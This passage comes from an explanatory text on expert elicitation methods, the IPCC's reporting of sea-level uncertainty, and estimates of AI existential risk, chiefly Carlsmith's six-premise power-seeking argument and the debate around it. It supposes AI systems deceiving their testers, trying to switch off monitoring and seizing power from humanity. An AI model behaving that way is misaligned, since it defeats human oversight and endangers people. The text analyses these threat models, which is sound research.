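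Those three values divide the possible answers into four bands. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers fall in the lowest band, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formulas. Let N be the number of seed questions, pₖ the expected share of true answers in band k, and sₖ the share that actually fell there. The analyst calculates

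T = 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ),

which is zero when the shares match perfectly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by bad luck, according to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means that luck is a poor excuse.

An expert could score well on calibration by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so the method also has an information score. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's values and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. The information score is the average of Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ) over all questions, where rₖ is the fraction of this extended range that band k covers. The score is higher when an expert puts most of the probability in a small part of the range. An expert's weight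 is proportional to the calibration score times the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off.

Take two invented experts and 20 seed questions, and rescale each question so that its range runs from 0 to 100. Both experts always give 50 as their middle value, but one gives wide ranges and the other narrow ones:

| | Well-calibrated expert | Overconfident expert |
|---|---|---|
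| 5%, 50% and 95% values | 20, 50, 80 | 45, 50, 55 |
| True answers in the four bands | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Calibration score | 0.62 | 0.00014 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.76 |
| Product | 0.14 | 0.00024 |

The overconfident expert is almost eight times as informative as the other, but half of the true answers fall outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them. The other expert's product of calibration and information scores is nearly 600 times higher. With a cut-off of 0.01, the overconfident expert gets no weight.

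Whether an expert passes depends on the number of questions. An expert who misses five answers out of ten is as overconfident as one who misses ten out of 20, but only the first can pass, with a score of about 0.014. The ice-sheet study used 16 seed questions instead of the traditional ten, which made its test stricter.

The cut-off also discourages experts from gaming the score, because it means they can earn the highest expected weight in the long run only by stating their real beliefs. The theory requires some cut-off but does not determine its level. Analysts often choose the level that gives the combined panel the best score on the seed questions. In the ice-sheet study that would have left two experts, so Bamber and colleagues chose 0.01 to keep more.

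### Sea level in 2100

The analysts removed the answers of two of the 22 experts because they had misunderstood a definition or a baseline. Eight of the other 20 passed the cut-off. In the supplement by Bamber and colleagues, calibration scores range from 0.52 down to about one in 100 million, while information scores differ by less than a factor of three. The experts' weights therefore depended almost entirely on calibration, and the two best-calibrated experts received 58% of the total weight.

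The authors then added other research on the remaining causes of sea-level rise, such as the expansion of warming seawater. All figures are in centimetres above the level of 2000, with 90% ranges in brackets:

| Warming by 2100 | From ice sheets | Total rise |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 (3 to 81) | 69 (36 to 126) |
| 5°C | 51 (7 to 178) | 111 (62 to 238) |

The 90% range for 5°C therefore included a rise of more than two metres, over twice the upper value in the IPCC's previous assessment.

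Weighting all 20 experts equally would have given a higher central estimate. For 5°C, their simple average has a median of 81 cm from the ice sheets and a 90% range of 12 to 177 cm. The weighted combination of the two top scorers has a median of 51 cm and a range of 1 to 130 cm. Both calculations treat the processes as independent and omit about 8 cm for melting that was already under way. Among the eight experts who passed, the weights made little difference. With dependence included, the median is 43 cm with performance weights and 46 cm with equal weights. Excluding 12 experts seems to have changed the answer much more than weighting the remaining eight by performance, although the comparison is inexact because only the eight-expert estimates include dependence.

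The seed questions give only moderate grounds for preferring the lower figure. The weighted combination of eight experts had a calibration score of 0.63, but the equal-weight combination of all 20 scored 0.13 and would have passed the same cut-off. Its main fault was wider ranges. The other twelve experts were each overconfident, but in different directions, so their errors largely cancelled out.

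The tests also failed to reveal a serious misunderstanding, because a good score on the seed questions doesn't show that an expert has read the real question as intended. Much of the West Antarctic ice rests on ground below sea level, so part of it already displaces water and doesn't raise sea level when it melts. Four of the 22 experts had counted this ice in their discharge figures. One of them had a high calibration score and a large weight, and the analysts had to use a model to correct that expert's answers.

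### Does performance weighting help?

The best evidence comes from professional panels that used Cooke's method on other subjects. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, analysed 33 of these panels from 2006 to 2015. In a later paper on the same panels, they reported that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. This is a strong reason to test experts in some way, whatever one then does with the scores.

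Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of the 33 panels when both were scored on the same seed questions used to set the weights. This is a weak test, because the weights were fitted to those answers. The real answers would provide the best test, but they often take decades to arrive or never do, so Colson and Cooke used cross-validation, setting the weights with some of the seed questions and scoring the panel on the rest. When 80% of the questions set the weights, performance weighting had the better combined score in 26 of 33 panels. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur less than once in 1,000 times.

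The gain came from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted panels were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but somewhat less well calibrated. Whether that is an improvement depends on how one weighs informativeness against calibration, and the combined score weighs them in the same way as Cooke's weights do. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) raises this objection to an earlier comparison, in which performance weighting scored higher in 44 of 45 cases. Someone planning a sea wall might reasonably prefer equal weights, because a sea level outside the predicted range would do them more harm than a wide range would.

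Other researchers have found smaller gains or none. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites three studies in which equal weighting did about as well as the alternatives or only slightly worse. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time, predicted it from the others, and found no clear advantage for performance weights. Cooke replied that this procedure is biased, because leaving out a question raises the weight of the experts who got it wrong, and the test then scores the panel on that question. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, reviewed several such attempts to split the questions. Other splits have a problem too, since a small training set has too few questions to distinguish good experts from bad ones, and a large one leaves only a few questions to score.

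Calleo adds a newer objection, that the calibration score treats seed questions as independent when they often are not. If all the questions concern glaciers in the same unusually warm decade, one surprise pushes every answer in the same direction and makes a well-calibrated expert look incompetent. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should have rejected 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions carries more information than about 15 independent ones. A strict cut-off may therefore exclude some well-calibrated experts.

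The hardest objection to answer is that seed questions may not resemble the real one. A question about one year's melting in Iceland is very different from one about the collapse of Antarctic ice cliffs over a century. Defenders reply that seed questions mainly test how well people judge the limits of their knowledge, and that someone who gives ranges that are too narrow for Iceland will probably do the same for Antarctica. This is plausible, but few studies can check it because the answers to the real questions aren't known. In some subjects, the seed questions can be closer to the real ones. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), the facilitator tested experts on past changes in food prices before asking them about future ones.

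Bamber and colleagues found that dropping any single seed question or expert changed the panel's scores little, and that the two workshops agreed fairly well. With the best cut-off for each panel, the US median for 5°C was 48 cm and the European median was 42 cm. But the two groups had read the same papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements would be.

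The rule for merging opinions can matter as much as the weights. Bamber and Aspinall's earlier exercise gave a 95% value of 84 cm for the ice sheets by 2100. Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal reanalysed the same answers with a method that gave outlying experts less influence, and got 53 cm. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) defended the original approach in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*. The dispute is partly about what to average. Suppose one expert is sure a quantity lies between 0 and 10 and another is sure it lies between 90 and 100. Averaging their percentiles gives a range of 45 to 55, which both rule out. Cooke's method averages their probability distributions instead, which keeps both possibilities.

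### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

Other methods try to improve experts' answers by controlling how the experts interact. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, uses anonymous rounds to try to stop senior or forceful people from dominating. But answers can converge because people drift towards the middle of the group without learning anything.

In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts meet in the same room and write down their own judgements before discussing their differences with a trained facilitator. They then agree on one probability distribution that a rational, impartial observer might hold after hearing the whole discussion. This is meant to correct a fault of mechanical averaging, which gives a number the same weight whether the reasons behind it are good or bad. The method relies heavily on the facilitator, and it lacks the anonymity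 that protects members of a Delphi panel from forceful colleagues.

The IDEA protocol combines parts of both. The letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts research the question and answer privately, compare anonymous answers and discuss them, answer privately again, and leave the analyst to average the second answers, usually with equal weights. For each quantity, they answer four questions in order:

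1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, as a percentage, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

In IDEA, experts give their lowest and highest estimates before their best guess. This order is meant to reduce overconfidence, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. Experts also choose their own confidence level, because many find it hard to produce a range that matches a set level such as 90%. The analyst then rescales all the ranges to a common level. If an expert gives a low of 20, a high of 45 and a best guess of 30 with 60% confidence, the distances from the best guess are 10 and 15. Multiplying both by 80/60 gives an 80% range of about 17 to 50. This assumes that the range widens in proportion to confidence, which is only a convenient guess.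 Researchers have since used IDEA to estimate the risk of AI-enabled cybercrime.

Mark Burgman, one of the developers of IDEA, also wants experts to be tested. In the University of Cambridge's *Experts Only*, Burgman and the conservation scientist William Sutherland point out that highly regarded experts often judge no better than novices, and argue that policymakers should examine expert estimates as critically as data. However, *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* reports a lack of empirical support for almost every methodological choice an analyst has to make. Discussion can also make experts less confident, as it did in a study of threats to New Zealand bays, *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*.

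### When not to ask

Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has run elicitations for decades, set limits on their use in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014). He argues that elicitation should build on the best available research rather than serve as a cheap replacement for it. Analysts should use it only when that research leaves too much unknown for a decision that cannot be delayed. The ice-sheet study meets this condition because cities are planning sea defences now and better models may take decades.

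Morgan's other condition is that some experts must know enough to make informed predictions. Some subjects have many specialists but none who can do this. Glaciologists can at least reason from physics and from how the ice behaved in past warm periods. Morgan also warns that combining judgements does not always make sense. If half of a panel believes that ice cliffs will collapse and half does not, an average hides the disagreement, which is what a reader most needs to see.

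### How the IPCC reported the numbers

The IPCC used the ice-sheet study in its Sixth Assessment Report but kept it apart from its main projection. It has two scales for uncertainty, which Allan, Arias and colleagues (2021), in *Climate Change 2021*, explain in a footnote to the summary for policymakers. Confidence describes the quality of the evidence and how far it agrees, in five steps from very low to very high. Likelihood gives a probability in words:

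| Probability | Term |
|---|---|
| At most 1% | Exceptionally unlikely |
| At most 10% | Very unlikely |
| At most 33% | Unlikely |
| Between 33% and 66% | About as likely as not |
| At least 66% | Likely |
| At least 90% | Very likely |
| At least 99% | Virtually certain |

The bands overlap, so an event with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely". The scale also has no divisions below 1%, so the same words cover a risk of 1 in 200 and one of 1 in a billion.

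For sea level, the IPCC gave a likely range based only on processes that it could project with at least medium confidence. It then gave a wider, low-confidence range that also drew on Bamber and colleagues and on a model with collapsing ice cliffs. For very high emissions, in metres above the average for 1995–2014, the projections for 2100 were:

| Basis | Median | 17th to 83rd percentile |
|---|---|---|
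| Medium-confidence processes only | 0.77 | 0.63 to 1.02 |
| Ice sheets from Bamber and colleagues | 1.01 | 0.70 to 1.61 |
| Combined low-confidence projection | 0.88 | 0.63 to 1.61 |

The experts' figure sets the upper end of the combined range. The 95th percentile of the low-confidence projection reached 2.3 metres. The IPCC wrote that it could not robustly quantify how likely the poorly understood processes were to raise sea level further before 2100. In the summary for policymakers, as quoted by RealClimate (2021), it expressed this by saying that a rise "approaching 2 m by 2100" could not be ruled out.

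Keeping the two ranges apart avoided false precision, because readers could see which numbers rested on well-understood physics. But the readers who most need the upper end, such as engineers designing flood barriers, learn only that such a rise is possible, not how likely it is. Bamber and colleagues' earlier results imply a roughly one in ten chance that the sea would rise by over two metres with 5°C of warming, but the IPCC judged the evidence too weak to endorse such a figure.

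Describing probabilities in words adds errors of its own. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probability each one conveyed. In their first experiment, published in 2009, readers gave probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They took "very likely" to mean a good deal less than 90%, and "very unlikely" to mean more than 10%. Letting people consult the IPCC's table of definitions did not solve the problem. Readers' answers also varied with their political ideology and their views on climate change. Putting the numbers in the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought answers closer to the intended meaning. In 2014 the team reported the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages.

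The Sixth Assessment still printed most of its probability terms without numbers and defined them in a footnote. Readers tend to read such terms as closer to 50% than intended, which matters more for rare catastrophes than for ordinary weather. Someone who takes "very unlikely" to mean 20% overstates a 5% risk by a factor of four and a 0.1% risk by a factor of 200.

### Seed questions for AI

An AI seed question would need an answer that the analyst knows, or will soon know, but the experts don't. Unpublished results of completed safety tests would work well, such as the percentage of trials in which a model tried to switch off its monitoring software. Employees of the company that ran the test would have to skip that question. The analyst could also ask for near-term forecasts, such as the number of days between a model's release and the first public report that someone has bypassed its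 safeguards. Both kinds of question have numerical answers, so experts can give 5%, 50% and 95% values.

An analyst would need at least ten such questions, and preferably more, spread across different companies, kinds of system and sources of danger. It would be hard to make the questions independent, because one unexpectedly capable model could make every expert's answers too low at once, just as one warm decade can with answers about glaciers.

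Analysts can already use seed questions to weight AI systems the way they weight human experts. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports that combining several language models' answers with Cooke's weights gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, and that the weights helped identify unreliable models. But questions with settled answers don't test whether a model or a person can judge an unprecedented event.

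The seed questions would also have to resemble the guesses that go into a risk estimate. Those guesses are mostly conditional probabilities, so a good seed question might be how often models that could deceive their testers did so. Such questions could test experts on the early steps of a chain, where similar events already happen in laboratories. The last steps, such as a permanent loss of human control, have no past cases, so an expert's weight on them would have to come from their scores on much more ordinary events. Those events would differ from the ones being judged by more than Iceland's ice caps differ from Antarctica.

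## Carlsmith's six premises: multiplying conditional guesses about AI

In the best-known chain of guesses about AI risk, one person supplied the numbers for all six steps. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, estimated the probability that by 2070 AI systems will escape human control and permanently take power from humanity in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He was then working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, on a team that examined the beliefs behind its spending. Carlsmith recalled in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the team hoped a thoughtful outsider who did not trust the foundation's staff could read its reports and either be persuaded or show where they went wrong. Giving each step its own number helps because a critic can point to the one that looks wrong.

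### The chain and its numbers

Carlsmith's argument is about advanced, planning and strategically aware AI systems, which he calls APS systems. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. Money, computers and influence help with almost any goal, so a system whose goals differ from what its makers intended may have a reason to seize power and resist correction. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence.

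Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true:

| By 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
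| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5%.

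Carlsmith put much more thought into some of these numbers than others. The 65% for premise 1 came from other research at Open Philanthropy and from expert and personal opinion, which the report does not discuss. The 40% for premise 3 depends on how hard it is to make a system safe in the conditions it will actually meet, and on how many unsafe systems would still look good enough to release. Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems unless systems actively deceived their testers, and he did not know how common that would be. Premise 4 gets a higher figure because, if premises 2 and 3 hold, people are probably building systems that are both unsafe and tempting. Premise 5 gets only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is still very far from the end of human control. Carlsmith admitted that he had not thought much about premise 6.

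Carlsmith wanted readers to hold the numbers "very lightly", and the premises are too vague for a prediction market. Low-end and high-end guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and even the central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with Carlsmith's mood. That estimate might be too high, because very specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong and because most of the people Carlsmith discussed AI risk with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it. But a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, so the product is a lower bound. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for that.

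In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, in a note that gives no new numbers for the premises. If the other estimates stayed the same, certainty about premise 1 would raise the product only to 7.9%, and certainty about the first two premises would raise it to 9.9%. Faster progress in AI therefore cannot explain the whole increase. Carlsmith must also have become more worried about at least one later premise, or about routes to catastrophe outside the chain. On moving to the AI company Anthropic in late 2025, Carlsmith reported being substantially more worried about this kind of catastrophe than the typical person there.

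### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the report, and twelve of them let it publish their numbers. Their totals run from 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million, to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. Six sets of numbers, including Carlsmith's own, show how different the routes to a total can be:

| | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Safety is harder | 4. $1 trillion damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
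|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 1.7% | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Joseph Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
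| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, arrived at a total about 230,000 times lower than Carlsmith's. Premise 3 accounts for a factor of 400 of the difference, premise 5 for a factor of 80, and the other four together for only about 7. Aschenbrenner's total is ten times lower than Carlsmith's because Aschenbrenner expected the technology to take longer and gave each of the last two premises about half of Carlsmith's probability. Kokotajlo, a forecaster, was more pessimistic than Carlsmith about every premise, especially premises 3 and 5.

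Wallace and the software engineer both put the risk at 2%, but the matching totals conceal disagreement about almost everything else. Wallace, a philosopher, doubted that anyone would build APS systems by 2070 but expected serious trouble if someone did. The engineer was nearly sure that they would be feasible but doubted that they would do a trillion dollars of damage. If it became clear tomorrow that such systems were feasible, the risk would be about 17% by Wallace's numbers and 2.5% by the engineer's.

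In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) explains the doubt behind the tiny figure for premise 3. An agent can find something useful for its goals without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if certain to get away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law matter too. The argument for catastrophe needs AI systems that want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Some theorems about power-seeking show only that certain simple agents tend to keep their options open or avoid being shut down. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines the leading defences of instrumental convergence and concludes that none establishes a version strong enough for the argument.

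These papers give good grounds for saying that premise 3 is unproven, but an unproven claim can still be likely, so they don't by themselves justify a probability of 1 in 1,000. To go that low, a reviewer needs positive reasons to expect that safe systems will be about as easy to build as unsafe ones. Thorstad also restates Carlsmith's premises without the condition that the earlier ones are true. This is fine for judging whether a premise has good support, but assigning probabilities to the restated premises and multiplying them would misuse the product rule.

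The twelve reviews are a poor sample of expert opinion, since Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask and nobody tested the reviewers on seed questions. Reviewers had instructions to read the report before answering (Aschenbrenner 2021, *Alignment report reviewer questions*), so they could see Carlsmith's numbers before giving their own. Four of the 11 who put a number on premise 2 gave his 80%, and Aschenbrenner's figures match Carlsmith's on three of the six premises. This may be real agreement, but people tend to stay close to the first number they see, which is why protocols such as IDEA collect private answers before anyone sees another person's.

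### The superforecasters' two answers

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put almost the same questions to 21 superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments. They first answered alone, then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined in. They gave their final answers in May 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' median |
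|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safety is harder | 40% | 58% |
| 4. $1 trillion damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Stated total | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's figure, but their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his. They apparently expected people to build dangerous systems and then bring them under control.

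The superforecasters gave premise 6 a probability of 40%, which implies that a permanent loss of human control would more likely than not fall short of an existential catastrophe. Unlike their other answers, this is largely a judgement about what makes a future good, and a record of forecasting elections is little help with that. Replacing their 40% with Carlsmith's 95% raises their product from 0.2% to 0.5%.

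When Good Judgment asked directly for the probability that all six premises were true, the median was 1%, five times the product of the medians. Nobody need have made a mistake for this to happen. Suppose three forecasters judge a chain of two steps:

- the first gives 20% and 90%, which multiply to 18%;
- the second gives 90% and 20%, which also multiply to 18%;
- the third gives 20% for both, which multiply to 4%.

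The median for each step is 20%, so the product of the medians is 4%. But the median of the three forecasters' own products is 18%, which is 4.5 times as high, even though they all multiplied correctly. With other sets of guesses, the product of the medians can be higher instead. The two methods are sure to agree only in special cases, such as when the same person has the middle answer at every step and for the whole chain.

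The gap could also come from people who rejected the product of their own probabilities. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the premises multiply to 44%, but he gave a total of 65%. Some forecasters may also have treated 1% as the smallest number worth giving. We can't distinguish these explanations from the medians alone. But it would be a mistake to treat 0.2% as the superforecasters' real opinion, because possibly none of them held it.

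The same group gave a 40% chance that someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, by 2070. If that happened, they gave a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%, though this question has a later deadline than Carlsmith's and defines the technology differently. Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only slightly in response. The superforecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far a record on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones.

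### The multiple-stage fallacy

Kokotajlo and Nate Soares, the reviewer with the highest total, both worried that a long chain of premises would make the risk look too small. In 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who worked with Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was Nate Silver's six-stage forecast of Donald Trump's nomination. By then Trump had got through four stages. Silver's estimate of 50% per stage implied a 25% chance of getting through the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

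According to Yudkowsky, the most important cause is failing to condition on the earlier steps. Even people who know they should assume those steps have happened find it hard to change their minds as much as they would if they had watched them happen. In the earlier example of good and bad AI regulation, proper conditioning raised the answer from 11.8% to 27.4%.

People also dislike giving high probabilities, and Yudkowsky thought this was especially true of those who have read about overconfidence. To match the markets' 74% for Trump's last two stages, a forecaster would have had to give roughly 90% for one and 80% for the other, which would have sounded rash. Someone who never goes above 80% can make anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to add steps. The third cause is ignoring other routes to the same outcome, which makes steps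 look necessary when they are not.

Soares applied this criticism to the AI chain in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. If people who try to look reasonably uncertain drift towards 50% at every step, their estimate for a chain of n steps moves towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith had given the argument in both six-step and three-step versions, and his 5% estimate falls between these values. Soares feared that the report's probabilities were "mostly an exercise in deploying the multi-stage fallacy".

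Carlsmith's three-step version tests this. It combines premises 4 to 6 and leaves out the premise about incentives, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. If he had been drifting towards middling numbers, the shorter chain should have given a much higher total. Instead, his typical probability per step (the geometric mean) fell from 61% in the six-step version to 36%. This is weak evidence in his favour, because he knew the first answer and tried to make the second consistent with it. Strictly, the three-step total should be higher than the six-step one, because it covers every future in which all six premises are true and some others. It is half a percentage point lower, which rounding could explain. A better test would give each version to a different group of people who had seen neither before.

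Soares made both a three-step and a six-step estimate. His three-step numbers, 85%, 95% and 95%, gave 77%. Before working out the six-step total, he guessed that it would be lower, and it was, at 69%. He was on guard against the fallacy, but using more steps still lowered his estimate by eight points. Both estimates were rough, but the gap between them is tiny compared with the gap between Soares and Carlsmith, who disagree mainly about AI. Soares expected companies to release systems with obvious faults under pressure from rivals. He also expected that AI capable of a trillion dollars of damage would usually be capable of killing everyone, which leaves little room for useful warnings. Carlsmith expected years of practical experience with weaker systems first.

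The forecaster Eli Lifland, whose total was 30%, objected to how the report frames the problem. He argued that people should ask how likely humanity is to reach a state in which nobody will release a system that takes over, much as players of strategy board games often plan around win conditions, positions from which they can be fairly confident of winning. Carlsmith instead estimates how likely a catastrophe is, which encourages readers to imagine one system or one developer. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of releasing a system that takes over, the chance that at least one does so is about 40%. Carlsmith agreed that reaching such a safe state matters, but he thought that estimating the chance of a good future in general would bring in too many other problems, such as people misusing AI and dangers unrelated to it.

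### The product rule and its misuse

Yudkowsky also cited, as an example of the fallacy, a blog post by the programmer Jeff Kaufman about the chance that cryonics will work. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman (2016) replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that every probability in that post was conditional on the earlier steps having gone well. He had left out other routes to revival because he thought them very unlikely, and put the most obvious one below 0.1%. He also denied being a motivated sceptic, since he had decided in advance to sign up if the probability was high enough.

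Kaufman accepted part of the criticism. He agreed that it is hard to imagine having seen three surprising things happen and then judge how likely a fourth would be, and he considered this a good reason to take such estimates less seriously. An early version of his model also had so many categories for "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure. But the product rule is a theorem, and a person who guesses the total directly still has to account for the same steps without seeing them. Businesses routinely estimate how many people who see an advertisement will buy something by multiplying the shares who pass each stage in between, and Kaufman reports that this works much better than guessing the final share. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament team, recalled in a comment under Yudkowsky's post that the team's best forecasters used such breakdowns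 all the time.

These examples support the method only for questions on which people get feedback. A business soon learns how many visitors buy something, and a tournament forecaster learns who won the election. Nobody has had that kind of feedback on premises 3 to 6.

In a reply published with Soares's comments, Carlsmith said that some outcomes do need many things to go a certain way, such as being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. A good breakdown has exactly as many separate conditions as the outcome does. If one hidden cause affects several steps, that cause should be a premise too. In Silver's case, the missing premise was that Trump was an unusually effective campaigner. Carlsmith saw fewer hidden causes in the AI chain, because the difficulty of making AI safe seems to have little to do with when AI arrives. But he was considering raising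 his probability for premise 5, since systems that can do a trillion dollars of damage may often be able to do far more.

Listing alternative routes to an outcome can produce the opposite error. Suppose someone names six ways AI could cause a catastrophe and gives each a 10% chance. Adding them gives 60%, which is right only if no two can happen together. If the routes are independent, the total is 47%, and if they always happen together, it is 10%. The 10% may itself be too high, since people who avoid extreme numbers avoid very low ones too. If each route really has a 1% chance and they are independent, the total is about 6%. The unpacking effect makes this worse, because a longer list makes an outcome seem more likely. People often make the same mistake without numbers when they conclude that disaster is likely because there are many paths to it.

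### Turning the chain around

Carlsmith tried to reduce the effect of wording by restating each premise as good news. In the three-step version, there is a 35% chance that nobody will be able to build APS systems. If somebody can, there is a 65% chance that safe ones won't be much harder to build. If safe ones are much harder to build, there is an 80% chance that APS systems won't cause a catastrophe. The total chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe is again about 95%. The rewording may help readers who think it virtuous to give any alarming claim a low number. But as Soares pointed out, the argument keeps the same structure, because disaster still requires every step to go wrong.

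A more demanding test is to write a chain for survival. The following list is one invented example. To keep control until 2070, humanity might need all of these:

1. Researchers find a reliable way to make powerful AI systems safe.
2. They find it before anyone builds such systems.
3. The leading developers use it, even if it costs them time and money.
4. Governments prevent less careful developers from releasing unsafe systems.
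5. People notice and shut down any dangerous systems that get through.
6. These arrangements last until 2070.

None of these sounds certain, so a cautious person might give each a probability of 60%, assuming that the earlier ones hold. The product is a 4.7% chance of survival and therefore a 95.3% chance of catastrophe. If the same person gives 60% to each of Carlsmith's six premises, the chance of catastrophe is 4.7%. Other guesses show the same pattern:

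| Guess for every step | Chance of catastrophe, using six steps to disaster | Chance of catastrophe, using six steps to survival |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| 60% | 4.7% | 95.3% |
| 70% | 11.8% | 88.2% |
| 80% | 26.2% | 73.8% |
| 90% | 53.1% | 46.9% |

When the guesses are middling, the result depends far more on which outcome is broken into steps than on the guesses themselves. A person who assigns 60% to each of six steps to disaster, and 60% to each of six conditions for survival, gets a 4.7% chance of catastrophe and a 4.7% chance of survival, although one or the other has to happen. The remaining probability, roughly 91%, belongs to futures in which at least one step to disaster fails and at least one condition for survival does too. All of these futures count as survival in the first calculation and as catastrophe in the second.

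Soares made the same point with a shorter list of conditions for survival. To survive, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and researchers who take safety seriously and are good at it. Someone trying to be sensibly uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares did not endorse those numbers.

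Carlsmith replied that the result depends on whether survival requires all three conditions. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and mediocre researchers might solve the problem if it is easy. If humanity dies in every future where at least one condition is missing, the chance of catastrophe is 77.5%. If it survives half of those futures, the chance is 39%, and if it survives 80%, the chance is 15.5%. For the chance to be Carlsmith's 5%, humanity would have to survive about 94% of those futures.

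The disaster chain similarly omits the probability of a catastrophe when at least one of its premises is false. Carlsmith's extra percentage point or two implies that this probability is 1–2% for a catastrophe from power-seeking AI. Lifland gave 30% for the six premises together and 35–40% for an existential catastrophe from AI by any route, which implies roughly 7–14% when at least one premise is false.

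## "Dissolving" AI risk: replacing single guesses with ranges

Carlsmith's 5% came from six single numbers. An analyst can instead give each step a range and use Monte Carlo simulation to multiply the ranges. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), the health economist Alex Bates did this with survey answers for a chain much like Carlsmith's and put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. Multiplying the average answers to the same survey gave 18.7%. Bates borrowed the method from a paper about extraterrestrial life, which used it to answer a somewhat different question.

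### Ranges in the Drake equation

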